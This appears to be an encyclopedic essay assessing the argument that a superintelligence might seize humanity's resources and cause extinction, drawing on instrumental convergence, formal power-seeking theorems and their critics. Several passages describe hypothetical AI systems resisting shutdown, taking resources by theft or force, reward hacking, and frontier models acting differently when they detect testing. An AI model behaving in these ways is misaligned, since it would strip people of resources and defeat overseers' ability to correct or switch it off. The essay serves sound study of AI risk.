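# Competition for resources with a superintelligence, and the case for taking human extinction seriously

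## The claim and the ideas it rests on

One argument holds that an artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than people could subjugate them or wipe them out because it had a use for the energy, matter and land they live on. The machine would not need to hate people. The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the argument's best-known illustration in 2015, in answers to Reddit users reproduced in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015). A teacher of AI had complained of having to hold "The Terminator Conversation" with every class. Hawking agreed that evil machines were the wrong worry and wrote, "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." He compared such a machine to someone running a hydroelectric project who floods a valley with an anthill in it, without hating ants. Hawking used the anthill again in his last book, excerpted in the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's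 last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018).

In the same session, a biologist asked why an AI would compete with anyone for resources. Species do so, the biologist argued, because billions of years of selection have favoured the ones that reproduce, and nobody has selected an AI for that. Hawking conceded that a designed AI could have any goals, but replied that survival and extra resources help with nearly all of them, which "can cause problems for humans whose resources get taken away".

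Much of the argument rests on that short reply. The anthill example shows that indifference can kill, but not that a superintelligence would want this particular valley or that building the dam here would take fewer resources than building it elsewhere. People also differ from ants in that they would have designed the superintelligence and would have something to sell it.

### The terms

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best humans at practically every cognitive task, though the definition sets no exact threshold. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) contrast it with artificial general intelligence, which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They suggest that a superintelligence might be as far above us as we are above frogs or fieldmice. It need not be conscious.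 The philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in their review *Artificial Intelligence*, prefer the term "supercapability" because what matters is skill at the tasks that win power.

The word now has a second, official meaning in the United States. In September 2026 the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", though Dickey pointed out in *AI by any other name?* that legal definitions stayed the same. An ordinary chatbot is a super intelligence in the official sense but not in the sense used here.

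Nobody has announced a superintelligence in that stricter sense, and Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, still described it as hypothetical in December. But existing AI is already formidable. Bauschard's (2026) list of events from a single week in late November 2026, in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, includes a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released by a mathematician working with the AI system Claude, and rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture in complexity theory, which two AI companies posted five hours apart. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, have since certified the Riemann proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported that some experts think superintelligence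 could follow as early as 2027.

An AI system is misaligned if its goals differ from those its developers intended, in ways people would object to. In a harmless example from Bales and colleagues, developers trained a system on a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points, which seemed a sensible stand-in for winning. The system learned to steer in circles, collecting points indefinitely, and never won the race.

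An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Either can happen without the other. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists extinction as one of four classes of existential catastrophe. Others include futures in which humanity survives but stagnates permanently, or flourishes technologically but in an irreparably flawed way. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, adds that only early extinction counts as a catastrophe, because the heat death of the universe guarantees extinction eventually.

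Extinction here means the death of every human being. A nuclear war that killed 99% of people would not be extinction. In that paper, Bostrom uses "humanity" more broadly to mean all intelligent life originating on Earth, so our deaths might not count as human extinction if a machine civilisation outlived us. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses the stricter definition, the disappearance of all living members of *Homo sapiens*.

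Two further outcomes leave people alive. Under subjugation they live and work on terms set by a stronger power they cannot remove. Under disempowerment they permanently lose the ability to shape what happens to them, whether or not anyone rules them deliberately. Suppose that AI systems come to control the world's power stations and farmland:

- If they turn all of it over to computing and everyone starves, that is extinction.
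- If a superintelligence keeps people on to work its mines, at hours and on rations that it sets, and no revolt can dislodge it, that is subjugation.
- If automated companies pay everybody a comfortable allowance, and no vote, lawsuit or strike can ever again change how anyone uses the land or the electricity, that is disempowerment, even though nobody gives an order.

Lasting subjugation always disempowers people, but they can also be disempowered without being subjugated. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that disempowerment could coincide with material prosperity. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people could lose control without any AI gaining it, because enough disruption would cause that loss on its own.

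### The argument in five premises

Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. Someone builds a superintelligence whose goals give little weight to people.
2. It wants ever more resources.
3. The resources people depend on are worth taking.
4. Taking them serves it better than trading for them or leaving them alone.
5. People cannot stop it.

Therefore it subjugates people, or they go extinct.

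Published versions usually divide the argument differently. Bales and colleagues ask why AI systems might seek power, why they might get it, why that would end in catastrophe, and why anyone would deploy such systems. Competition for resources comes under the third question, because AI systems might seize resources we rely on and use them for their own ends. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), includes it in a premise about power: a superintelligence could bring any resource on Earth, including humans, under its control.

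Premise 4 is stated separately because wanting something doesn't settle how to get it. People want land, for example, and mostly buy it. The condition already appears in the early literature. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines an AI whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. It might cooperate with people as long as that helps it calculate more decimals, but it turns on them once it expects to calculate more by destroying them. The danger therefore depends on which option the AI expects to yield more decimals, and that could be cooperation. Bostrom's footnote gives two reasons people would matter to the AI's decision: they might be threats, and "they certainly constitute physical resources".

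Each premise has to hold given the ones before it, so this argument fails if any one is false, but AI could still be dangerous. Sienicki and Sienicki describe other routes to the same outcomes, such as deliberate misuse, careless organisations and competitive pressure, and several of these don't require superintelligence. They also warn that evidence for one step in such a chain is not evidence for the whole chain.

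People who reject the conclusion reject different steps of the argument. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. One expects superintelligence soon but thinks its operators will keep it under control, so it fears whichever state or company builds it first. Another expects AI to take over much of human work without ever acquiring the radically new powers that premise 5 requires. Only the third, labeled the "extinction doctrine", accepts something like the full chain of premises, and it predicts either extinction or permanent disempowerment.

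That "or" matters because, even if all five premises are true and people lose the resources they depend on to something they can't stop, some of them might survive. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that extinction needs its own argument, since populations are scattered, their circumstances differ and some could adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. Anyone who claims extinction has to explain why none of these populations would survive.

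A separate planning claim is that the scenario is likely enough to act on now. Someone can think the five premises are possible and still reject this claim because the chance is tiny or the date remote. Someone can also accept it for other reasons. The Center for AI Safety's statement, which MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) quotes, calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", but doesn't mention resources. In 2015 Hawking thought the date was unknown, but he still wanted research to begin at once because working out how to make AI beneficial might take decades.

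### Where the argument came from

The oldest part of the claim is about capability. In 1965, I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked on Alan Turing's code-breaking team, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, held that human survival depended on building the machine early. In a passage quoted in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014; extract on Bookmate), Good wrote that it would be the last invention people need make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Premises 1 and 5 are both implicit in that proviso, but the passage doesn't mention resources.

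Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Acquiring resources is one of these drives. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of a talk from March 2008, gave the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot would resist being unplugged, because it can't win games while switched off. It would also seek space, time, free energy and matter, with no built-in reason to avoid hurting anyone in getting them. Omohundro ended by asking for very careful design, and did not present his argument as a prediction of disaster.

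Bostrom's 2012 paper generalized the drives into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means. Its second thesis is that high intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular final goal. His 2014 book added the scale of the possible harm. According to the Karlsruhe map, the book's central claim is that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of an explosion in machine intelligence.

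Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the claim with little hedging. Their 2025 book is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both work, names human extinction as the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like present methods. In *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the book's online supplement, they also say that the issue is indifference, not malice. They add a motive missing from the anthill analogy. Ants can't create a rival to the engineer, but people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and the first would then have to share the universe with it. On this account, a superintelligence has a reason to deal with people quickly, before it has any use for their land.

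### Whether its goals would leave people out

The first premise relies on Bostrom's second thesis, orthogonality, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. To show how little this skill implies about values, the paper uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner. Similarly, even if there are moral truths that any fully rational being would obey, a machine might plan brilliantly without being fully rational.

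Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, whose objection Bales and colleagues discuss, accept this for planning skill but deny that planning skill is enough to threaten humanity. They say a dangerous AI would need to be able to reflect on its own goals, and a system that could do so would look for ethical coherence and might not keep an arbitrary goal. Bales and colleagues reply that many people with general intelligence have threatened large parts of humanity without ever undergoing such a change. The reply does seem to show that reflection doesn't guarantee this change in minds like ours. Nobody knows whether the same holds for minds far beyond ours.

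The AI researcher Ben Goertzel raises a more practical doubt. Orthogonality concerns what is possible, whereas safety depends on the goals that real systems end up with, and human intentions, training material and training methods all constrain those goals. Bales and colleagues accept that the case for danger would be better if its defenders said more about which goals are likely. Goertzel's point weakens Bostrom's pi calculator example as a forecast, though perhaps not as an illustration.

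That point would be stronger if developers could reliably choose a system's goals, but at present they can't. The boat went wrong because its developers rewarded the wrong thing, but rewarding the right thing doesn't always help either. In another experiment that Bales and colleagues describe, a system learned to gather apples and avoid monsters in a virtual world, and to pick up shields for protection. When it was moved to a world without monsters, it kept collecting shields. These toy examples show that good behaviour in training is compatible with more than one goal, though they are a long way from an indifferent superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think the problem has persisted as the technology has advanced. They note that training rewards a system for what it does, while the reasons it does it remain largely unknown. Frontier systems can now frequently tell when they are being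 tested, and sometimes change their behaviour in response.

Commercial self-interest ought to help, since causing a catastrophe would be bad for business, as Bales and colleagues put the optimists' case. But it helps only with faults that appear before release, and only if competition leaves companies time to look for them. Rendall and colleagues themselves call it uncertain whether a superintelligence's goals would conflict with ours, which seems a fair description of premise 1. The experiments make the premise credible, but nothing yet makes it a safe prediction. The premise is also that a superintelligence would give people little weight, rather than none, and one that cared about them even slightly might behave quite differently from one that didn't care at all.

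## Why almost any goal gives a reason to acquire resources

The second premise is that a superintelligence would want ever more resources. Omohundro and Bostrom both argue that a system good at pursuing almost any other goal would also want resources, even if nobody designed it to.

### The chess robot and the paperclip maximiser

Omohundro defines an intelligent system simply as one that has a goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it, whatever its design. If the system can also alter itself, it has reason to make its preferences consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and fuel without ever becoming better off by their own standards. A system that finds such a loop in its own preferences would do better to remove it. Economists have proved that an agent nobody can exploit in this way behaves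 as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is.

When the system compares plans, those that gather more resources usually score higher. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) says the chess robot would want more computing power, and money for chess books and tutors. It could earn the money, but it could also rob banks, and a utility function that counts only games won wouldn't penalize the robbery. The robot would also try to get resources early, because it could then use them for longer and nobody else could use them. For resources that somebody else already has, Omohundro lists the robot's options as "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder".

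Real chess programs do none of this, because they search only through board positions, which don't represent the plug. The argument applies only to a system that has a model of the wider world and can act in it.

The standard example of such a system is the paperclip maximiser. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom imagined a well-meaning team of programmers who make a big mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals and build a machine whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The example is useful because wanting to make paperclips plainly involves no wish to hurt people, and because the machine would never have made enough of them to be finished.

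In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare resources to petrol, which almost all drivers need wherever they are going. But drivers usually stop at one tank, and the premise is that almost any goal gives a reason to acquire ever more resources. Bostrom anticipates this objection in *The Superintelligent Will*. People accumulate wealth partly to impress other people, so a superintelligence with no peers might seem to need only enough computers to run its own mind. Bostrom replies that with mature technology, matter and energy can become almost anything, including faster thinking, backup copies and defences, so more of them always has some use. Getting more would also take far less effort, because a self-reproducing space probe builds its successors out of what it finds, and whoever launches it has to build only the first. Even a superintelligence that cared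 only about its home planet could use other stars' resources to calculate better plans for that planet and to guard it.

Bostrom makes exceptions for agents that have no easy way to acquire resources and for agents facing rivals of similar power. He admits that nobody fully understands the strategic situation of agents with such rivals.

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, reduces the argument to two steps. The first is that an agent has a reason to do something if doing it promotes one of its goals, as putting up an umbrella promotes staying dry. The second is that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal a superintelligence could have. It follows that almost any superintelligence has a reason to acquire them. Sharadin objects that the argument depends on what "promotes" means, and argues that two accounts from the philosophical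 literature, one based on probability and the other on fit, fail to support the second step.

An agent can also have a reason to do something and still not do it. Most people have a reason to earn more money, but most of them stop working in the evening. A mathematical model of which plan an agent would choose can avoid both problems, though this approach has a drawback.

### A universe of regions

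Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built such a model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They warn that anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious will find their theorems trivial, but the model provides a list of the assumptions under which the argument works.

The model's universe consists of a finite number of regions, each in some state. At every time step, the agent picks one action for each region, which determines the region's next state. Actions can require resources, so the agent divides a pool of resources among the regions and can take only the actions that each region's share allows. An action may use up its share, preserve it, or increase it. Resources can include a machine for turning ore into steel, or the equipment the agent needs to reach a region at all.

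The agent gives each region's final state a score and adds the scores up:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here s₁ is the final state of region 1, and U₁(s₁) is that state's value to the agent. The agent picks a plan with the highest total value among those its resources permit.

Now suppose that people live in one of the regions. The agent is *indifferent* to that region if it gives the region the same score whatever happens there. An indifferent agent neither gains nor loses from people's deaths as such, and it acts in the region only to get resources it can use elsewhere.

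A *cheap lunch* is a series of actions in one region that may borrow resources, but returns them all and at some point yields something new. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take energy to make and later pay it back. (Their formal definition is stricter than the example, since each single action has to return whatever it borrowed.) A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs nothing to get started. They then prove three theorems:

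- Theorem 1: Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, and one of its best plans leaves enough resources idle for a cheap lunch there. Then at least one of its best plans takes resources from the region.
- Theorem 2: Suppose also that the region's resources would let the agent achieve more elsewhere than it could without them. Then every one of its best plans takes resources from the region.
- Theorem 3: Suppose instead that the agent does care about the region. Every best plan still takes resources from it if the improvement elsewhere is bigger than the most the agent could lose in the region itself.

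Let u be the best total score the agent can reach elsewhere without the region's resources, V the total it can reach elsewhere with them, and Δ the difference between its scores for the region's best and worst possible states. Theorem 3 applies when V > u + Δ. If Δ is 5 points for the human region, the agent will take resources from it to gain 6 points elsewhere. If the gain is only 4 points, the theorem doesn't apply, and the agent may or may not take them.

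Omohundro's remedy was to write some concern for others into the machine's goals and back it up with laws. In the model, however, a little concern can be insufficient. The amount needed depends on what the agent could achieve with the region's resources, and a more capable agent could presumably achieve more.

However, none of the three theorems is about killing people, and none specifies how much the agent takes. Installing a single solar panel on a hillside would count as taking resources from a region, and so would stripping the planet to bedrock.

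### The Bit Universe

To get a numerical result, Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of cells, each containing a 0, a 1 or an X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into an X. It can also spend a unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1, or a 1 to a 0. Its score for a region is the number of 1s in it, multiplied by a weight for how much the agent cares about that region.

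A small example has two regions of four cells each, and no energy at the start. The human region is 1010, which is how the people there have arranged it and like it. The other region is 0000, and each 1 in it would be worth one point.

Suppose the human region has weight zero. If the agent leaves that region alone, it must burn two cells in the other region to flip the remaining two, and it scores 2. If it burns all four human cells, it has the energy to flip all four zeros and scores 4. So every best plan leaves the human region as XXXX. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove more generally that if there are at least as many zeros elsewhere as there are cells in the human region, every best plan burns all the human cells, or all but one.

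With a positive weight the outcome varies:

| Weight of the human region | Human region at the end | Other region at the end | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | XXXX | 1111 | 4 |
| 0.25 | XXXX | 1111 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 1X1X | 111X | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1111 | 1XXX | 9 |

At a weight of 0.25, the agent values the 1s in the human region but still burns them. Theorem 3 applies here because the agent could lose at most one point in that region (four 1s at a quarter of a point each), while the energy from the human cells raises its score elsewhere from 2 to 4. The theorem stops applying once the weight reaches 0.5. At 0.75, the agent spares the two 1s and burns the two 0s for fuel. At 2, it gives up most of the other region to turn the human one into 1111.

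The pattern 1010 doesn't survive at any weight, because the agent cares about 1s and the people wanted something else. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect the same of real agents, since human preferences are complicated and a machine's goals would probably have little to do with them. But an agent that gave its top score to whatever arrangement people had chosen, and gave that score enough weight, would leave 1010 alone. The paper allows for this solution, along with not building powerful maximisers at all.

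### Plenty elsewhere, and what the model leaves out

The physicist Frank Tipler has argued that resources are so abundant that powerful AI systems would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that resources are abundant, and that computers may well be easier to cool in space and sunlight easier to collect in the asteroid belt. But their agent can act in every region, so it will take resources from both the asteroids and the Earth as long as it has a use for more. Similarly, an oil company with a huge field in one country would still want a profitable one next door. Tipler would have to show that stripping the Earth takes more resources than it yields, which they find implausible given how much energy sunlight and living things provide here.

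They seem right that abundance elsewhere isn't enough. It is harder to judge what the agent would give up by using the Earth. Robots working on Earth can't also work in the asteroid belt, and the model accounts for this by requiring a cheap lunch to use only idle resources. If everything the agent owns already has a better use, Tipler's conclusion might hold for a while. It would fail once the agent had machines to spare, or if the Earth offered a free lunch.

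The model also rests on assumptions that might not hold for a real superintelligence. Its agent always finds the best possible plan, which would require something close to omniscience. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that their result may reveal little about the plans a particular limited algorithm would find, though they expect a powerful enough approximation to strip a region of resources if it could work out how. Their agent also judges only the final state of the universe, so it is indifferent to delay.

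In the model, the regions are separate and the agent's values are a sum over them. Real regions affect each other, since smoke, heat and refugees cross borders. Some values also can't be written as a sum. For example, an agent might want at least one planet to stay as it was, and no formula that scores each planet separately and adds up the results can express that. Later theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues don't require separate regions, though the philosopher David Thorstad disputes how much they establish about real AI.

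The model includes no rivals and no separate losses from conflict. The agent is outside its universe, so nothing can damage it unless the modeller adds a special rule, and the human cells in the Bit Universe don't fight back. The general model could treat a war as an action that uses up more than it yields. Such a war wouldn't be a cheap lunch, so the theorems wouldn't apply to it. We can't tell from the mathematics whether a war with humanity would be like that. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that an agent would trade with people while it gained more from trade than from force. They expect it to gain more from force if it has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate all rivals. The model thus supports premise 2 well for one kind of agent, but largely assumes premises 4 and 5.

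### Minsky's machine and the real proof

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis might consume the Earth to build supercomputers that could search through proofs more efficiently. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. In the version in LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, the machine uses up the whole solar system. Bales and colleagues give a less extreme example of the same reasoning, in which a theorem-proving AI seeks money to hire research assistants and pay for computing.

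*Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a staff member who isn't a mathematician told an unreleased version of the company's AI, Claude, to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none of them worked. Told to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, helper programs that each took on part of the job. It didn't find a proof, but it improved a related result. The hypothesis concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, and mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of them lie where it predicts. Claude raised that figure to 67.2%. It then had subagents look for mistakes, offered to write a paper, and recommended that a human number theorist check the result. Unlike Minsky's machine, which wouldn't stop, Claude needed encouragement to continue, and the staff member mostly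 contributed messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself".

The full proof came in November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a letter from Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician behind the proof. He describes steering the work towards the right setting, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The AI's explanation of the proof runs to more than 250,000 pages (Häggström, 2026, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*). Nobody outside the company knows how much computing the proof took, because Alpöge hasn't disclosed it. Grey Enlightenment (2026), in *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis…*, treats that gap as central to the story. But neither Anthropic's account nor Alpöge's letter describes Claude trying to get more computers than people gave it.

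The Bit Universe helps explain why it might not. Proving one theorem is like having a single 0 to flip. If the other region had contained only one 0, an indifferent agent would have needed to burn only one human cell, and if it already had a unit of energy, it would not have needed to burn any. Theorem 2 applies only when extra resources make a better outcome possible. Anthropic's existing computers were enough for the proof, so the Earth's other resources would not have helped.

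But a bounded task doesn't guarantee bounded behaviour. Bostrom considers an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that it has made exactly 32 and that each meets the specifications, then check again, and so on. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if the agent has nothing better to do and using resources has no downside, it never has a reason to stop. Claude also checked its work in August, using 13 of its roughly 60 subagents as validators, but then it stopped. The fact that it stopped is more informative than the fact that the task was finite, because it suggests that present systems, given a hard problem and a good deal of freedom, don't automatically behave like agents maximising the probability of success.

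This counts against the most sweeping version of the argument. In 2008 Omohundro expected almost any powerful AI to have dangerous drives unless it was designed with great care. A system that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis is powerful by 2008 standards, and it showed no sign of those drives on this task. Its developers may have designed it carefully enough, or it may not be the kind of agent Omohundro had in mind.

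Claude's good behaviour is much weaker evidence about how a superintelligence would behave. As far as anyone can tell, Claude had no open-ended goal that the Earth's resources would have served, and it had no realistic means of taking them. Even Bostrom's pi calculator cooperates until it expects to do better by turning against people, so Bostrom would predict good behaviour from a system as weak as Claude, whatever its goal.

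Yudkowsky took the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a warning. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he called it the mathematical result that people had most often named in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. He thinks the methods behind the proof should work for any task with a definite test of success, including making AI better at making AI. He compares the proof to a private company's announcement that it has produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which isn't weapons-grade but was made by a process that might be able to produce uranium that is. If he is right, someone may build a superintelligence sooner than most people expected. His argument is about capability and doesn't address whether such a system would want the Earth's resources.

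## Whether an AI would pursue resources without limit

Something can be useful to an agent that never tries to get it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

1. Power and resources would help an agent achieve its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them.
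3. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

The argument about resources needs the last of these claims, and each is harder to establish than the one before. Thorstad is sure that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. To predict whether someone will pursue money, you have to know what else they care about, not just whether money would help with a particular goal. Whether the pursuit becomes catastrophic depends on how far they would take it. Most people want some money, few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because people expect to fail, but also because most find world domination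 unappealing.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, adds that pursuing something has drawbacks. Being a billionaire might help Gallow, but Gallow isn't at all likely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and might not work. Some people reply that the drawbacks would be much smaller for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is just something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can call the drawbacks small without assuming something about the superintelligence's desires. This answer seems to overlook that delay and the risk of failure are drawbacks for nearly any goal, and that a more capable agent would usually face less of both.

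A machine may not share people's reasons for disliking bank robbery, which weakens the comparison between them. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with states, which can seek power without destroying all their competitors, perhaps because they give at least modest weight to the welfare of people abroad. But states also hold back because their rivals can retaliate, and a superintelligence might not have to worry about retaliation.

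A defender of the third claim could say that a misaligned AI would lack such scruples. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. A catastrophically misaligned AI would have to care far too little about disempowering people, or care so much about something else that the gains outweighed the harm, as in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model.

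Thorstad also doubts that training would produce anything so extreme. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad put this idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, it refused and said it would aim to save lives without creating unnecessary harm. In Thorstad's view, Russell's example assumes that developers must write a goal down as a crude formula, whereas language models already understand what people mean by such a request. GPT-4o's answer is good evidence of understanding but weaker evidence of motivation because, as Thorstad points out, a system that aimed to disempower humanity would gain little by telling us.

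### Two rooms and an off switch

Since informal arguments haven't persuaded the sceptics, some researchers have tried to prove that AI systems would seek power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) introduced the model that most later theorems extend. In this model, an agent moves between a fixed set of states, each with a reward, and chooses the moves that maximise its total reward. A discount factor between 0 and 1 sets how much the agent values the next period's reward relative to the present one's, and a patient agent's discount factor is near 1.

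In their main example, the agent starts at a point with three ways to go:

- It can shut down, and then it stays off for good.
- It can go left, into a room with two spots. It can stay at one of them as long as it likes, but if it visits the other it has to move on at the next step.
- It can go right, into a room with two spots, and stay at either.

Once it has entered a room, it can't go back to the start.

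Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well the agent could do from a state, averaged over many possible reward schemes:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here γ is the discount factor, V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for starting in s, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front converts the total into an amount per step.

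Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent is so patient that only its long-run average matters. If it shuts down, it gets one random number for ever, which is 1/2 on average. In the right room it can pick the better of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. In the left room it also averages 2/3 if the better spot happens to be the one where it can stay. Otherwise the best it can do is alternate between the two, which averages 1/2, so the left room's power is halfway between, at 7/12. The same assumptions also determine how often each choice is best:

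| Choice | Power | Share of random reward schemes for which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 0.50 | 24% |
| Go left | 0.58 | 29% |
| Go right | 0.67 | 47% |

The theorem doesn't require rewards to be random. It compares the different ways of assigning a scheme's rewards to states. If one arrangement makes going left better than going right, swapping the rewards of matching spots in the two rooms makes going right better. So, for any scheme, at least as many arrangements favour the right room as the left. Turner and colleagues mean "most" in this sense when they say that most reward functions favour seeking power.

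"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves a broader result for very patient agents and illustrates it with the video game Pac-Man. The example keeps the maze and the ghosts but replaces the usual score with an arbitrary reward for each state of the game. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends on a single final screen, whereas a living player can still reach thousands of different outcomes. Most reward schemes therefore favour staying alive, and by the same reasoning most favour avoiding shutdown.

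None of this mentions energy or land, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources, "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They say they don't yet formally understand if, when or why agents that seek power in their sense would disempower others. In one of their examples, seeking power is a detour for most goals. Their theorems cover only agents that behave optimally in finite worlds, although Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to generalize. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the assumption of optimal behaviour. Its results apply to any decision procedure that someone could redirect from one outcome to another by changing a setting, such as the goal it works towards.

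### Dreamland

Thorstad raises three objections to the theorems. One is that they concern whether an AI would resist being switched off, not whether it would want to disempower humanity. Resistance would matter a great deal if an AI already wanted to disempower humanity, but it doesn't show that the AI wants to. In the five-premise argument, the theorems therefore support the claim that people couldn't stop a superintelligence more than the claim that it would want ever more resources. Seeking power in the formal sense doesn't show a wish to disempower anyone either, since an agent whose only wish is to save the whales would also prefer to be in a good position to save them, and so would seek power in this sense.

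Another objection is to the shuffling. Thorstad describes an agent that values shutdown at 3, both spots in the left room at 2 and both in the right room at 1, so it shuts itself down. If you swap the 3 with one of the 1s, it goes right, and most other shuffles also lead it away from shutdown. But the agent acts on the values it has, and the shuffled ones matter only if it could easily have ended up with them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Being able to swap those numbers doesn't show that he could easily have had the opposite values, and adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes wouldn't make him more likely to commit one.

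Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They accept that developers usually try to specify a good reward, but warn that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking. Experiments with simple systems suggest that training goes wrong in less random ways than shuffling would. One system that Thorstad describes learned to open chests with keys. In a world with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Its developers didn't want this, but it was close to what they had trained it to do. Extra resources could still help a system pursue a goal that is slightly wrong in this way, so the example supports Thorstad's argument against the theorems more than it supports optimism about AI.

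The remaining objection is that developers could easily avoid the threat. They could replace the off state with a place called Dreamland, which the agent can never leave. Dreamland contains many states, all connected to one another, and each stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so by Turner and colleagues' own theorem most reward schemes favour going there. With 100 dream states and random rewards, the highest reward would be in Dreamland about 96% of the time.

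Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues two ways to respond. They could accept the result, in which case developers can remove the danger by telling AI systems about Dreamland. Or they could say that any sophisticated agent would realise that counting one sheep is much like counting another. But then they can't draw conclusions from the number of states, so the fact that shutdown is only one state no longer shows that agents will avoid it.

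This seems right about the counting, but it doesn't make Bostrom's pi calculator safe, because Dreamland and shutdown would be equally useless to an agent that cared only about decimals of pi. That agent is dangerous because of its particular goal, and the theorems give no information about which goals are likely.

### Keeping options open

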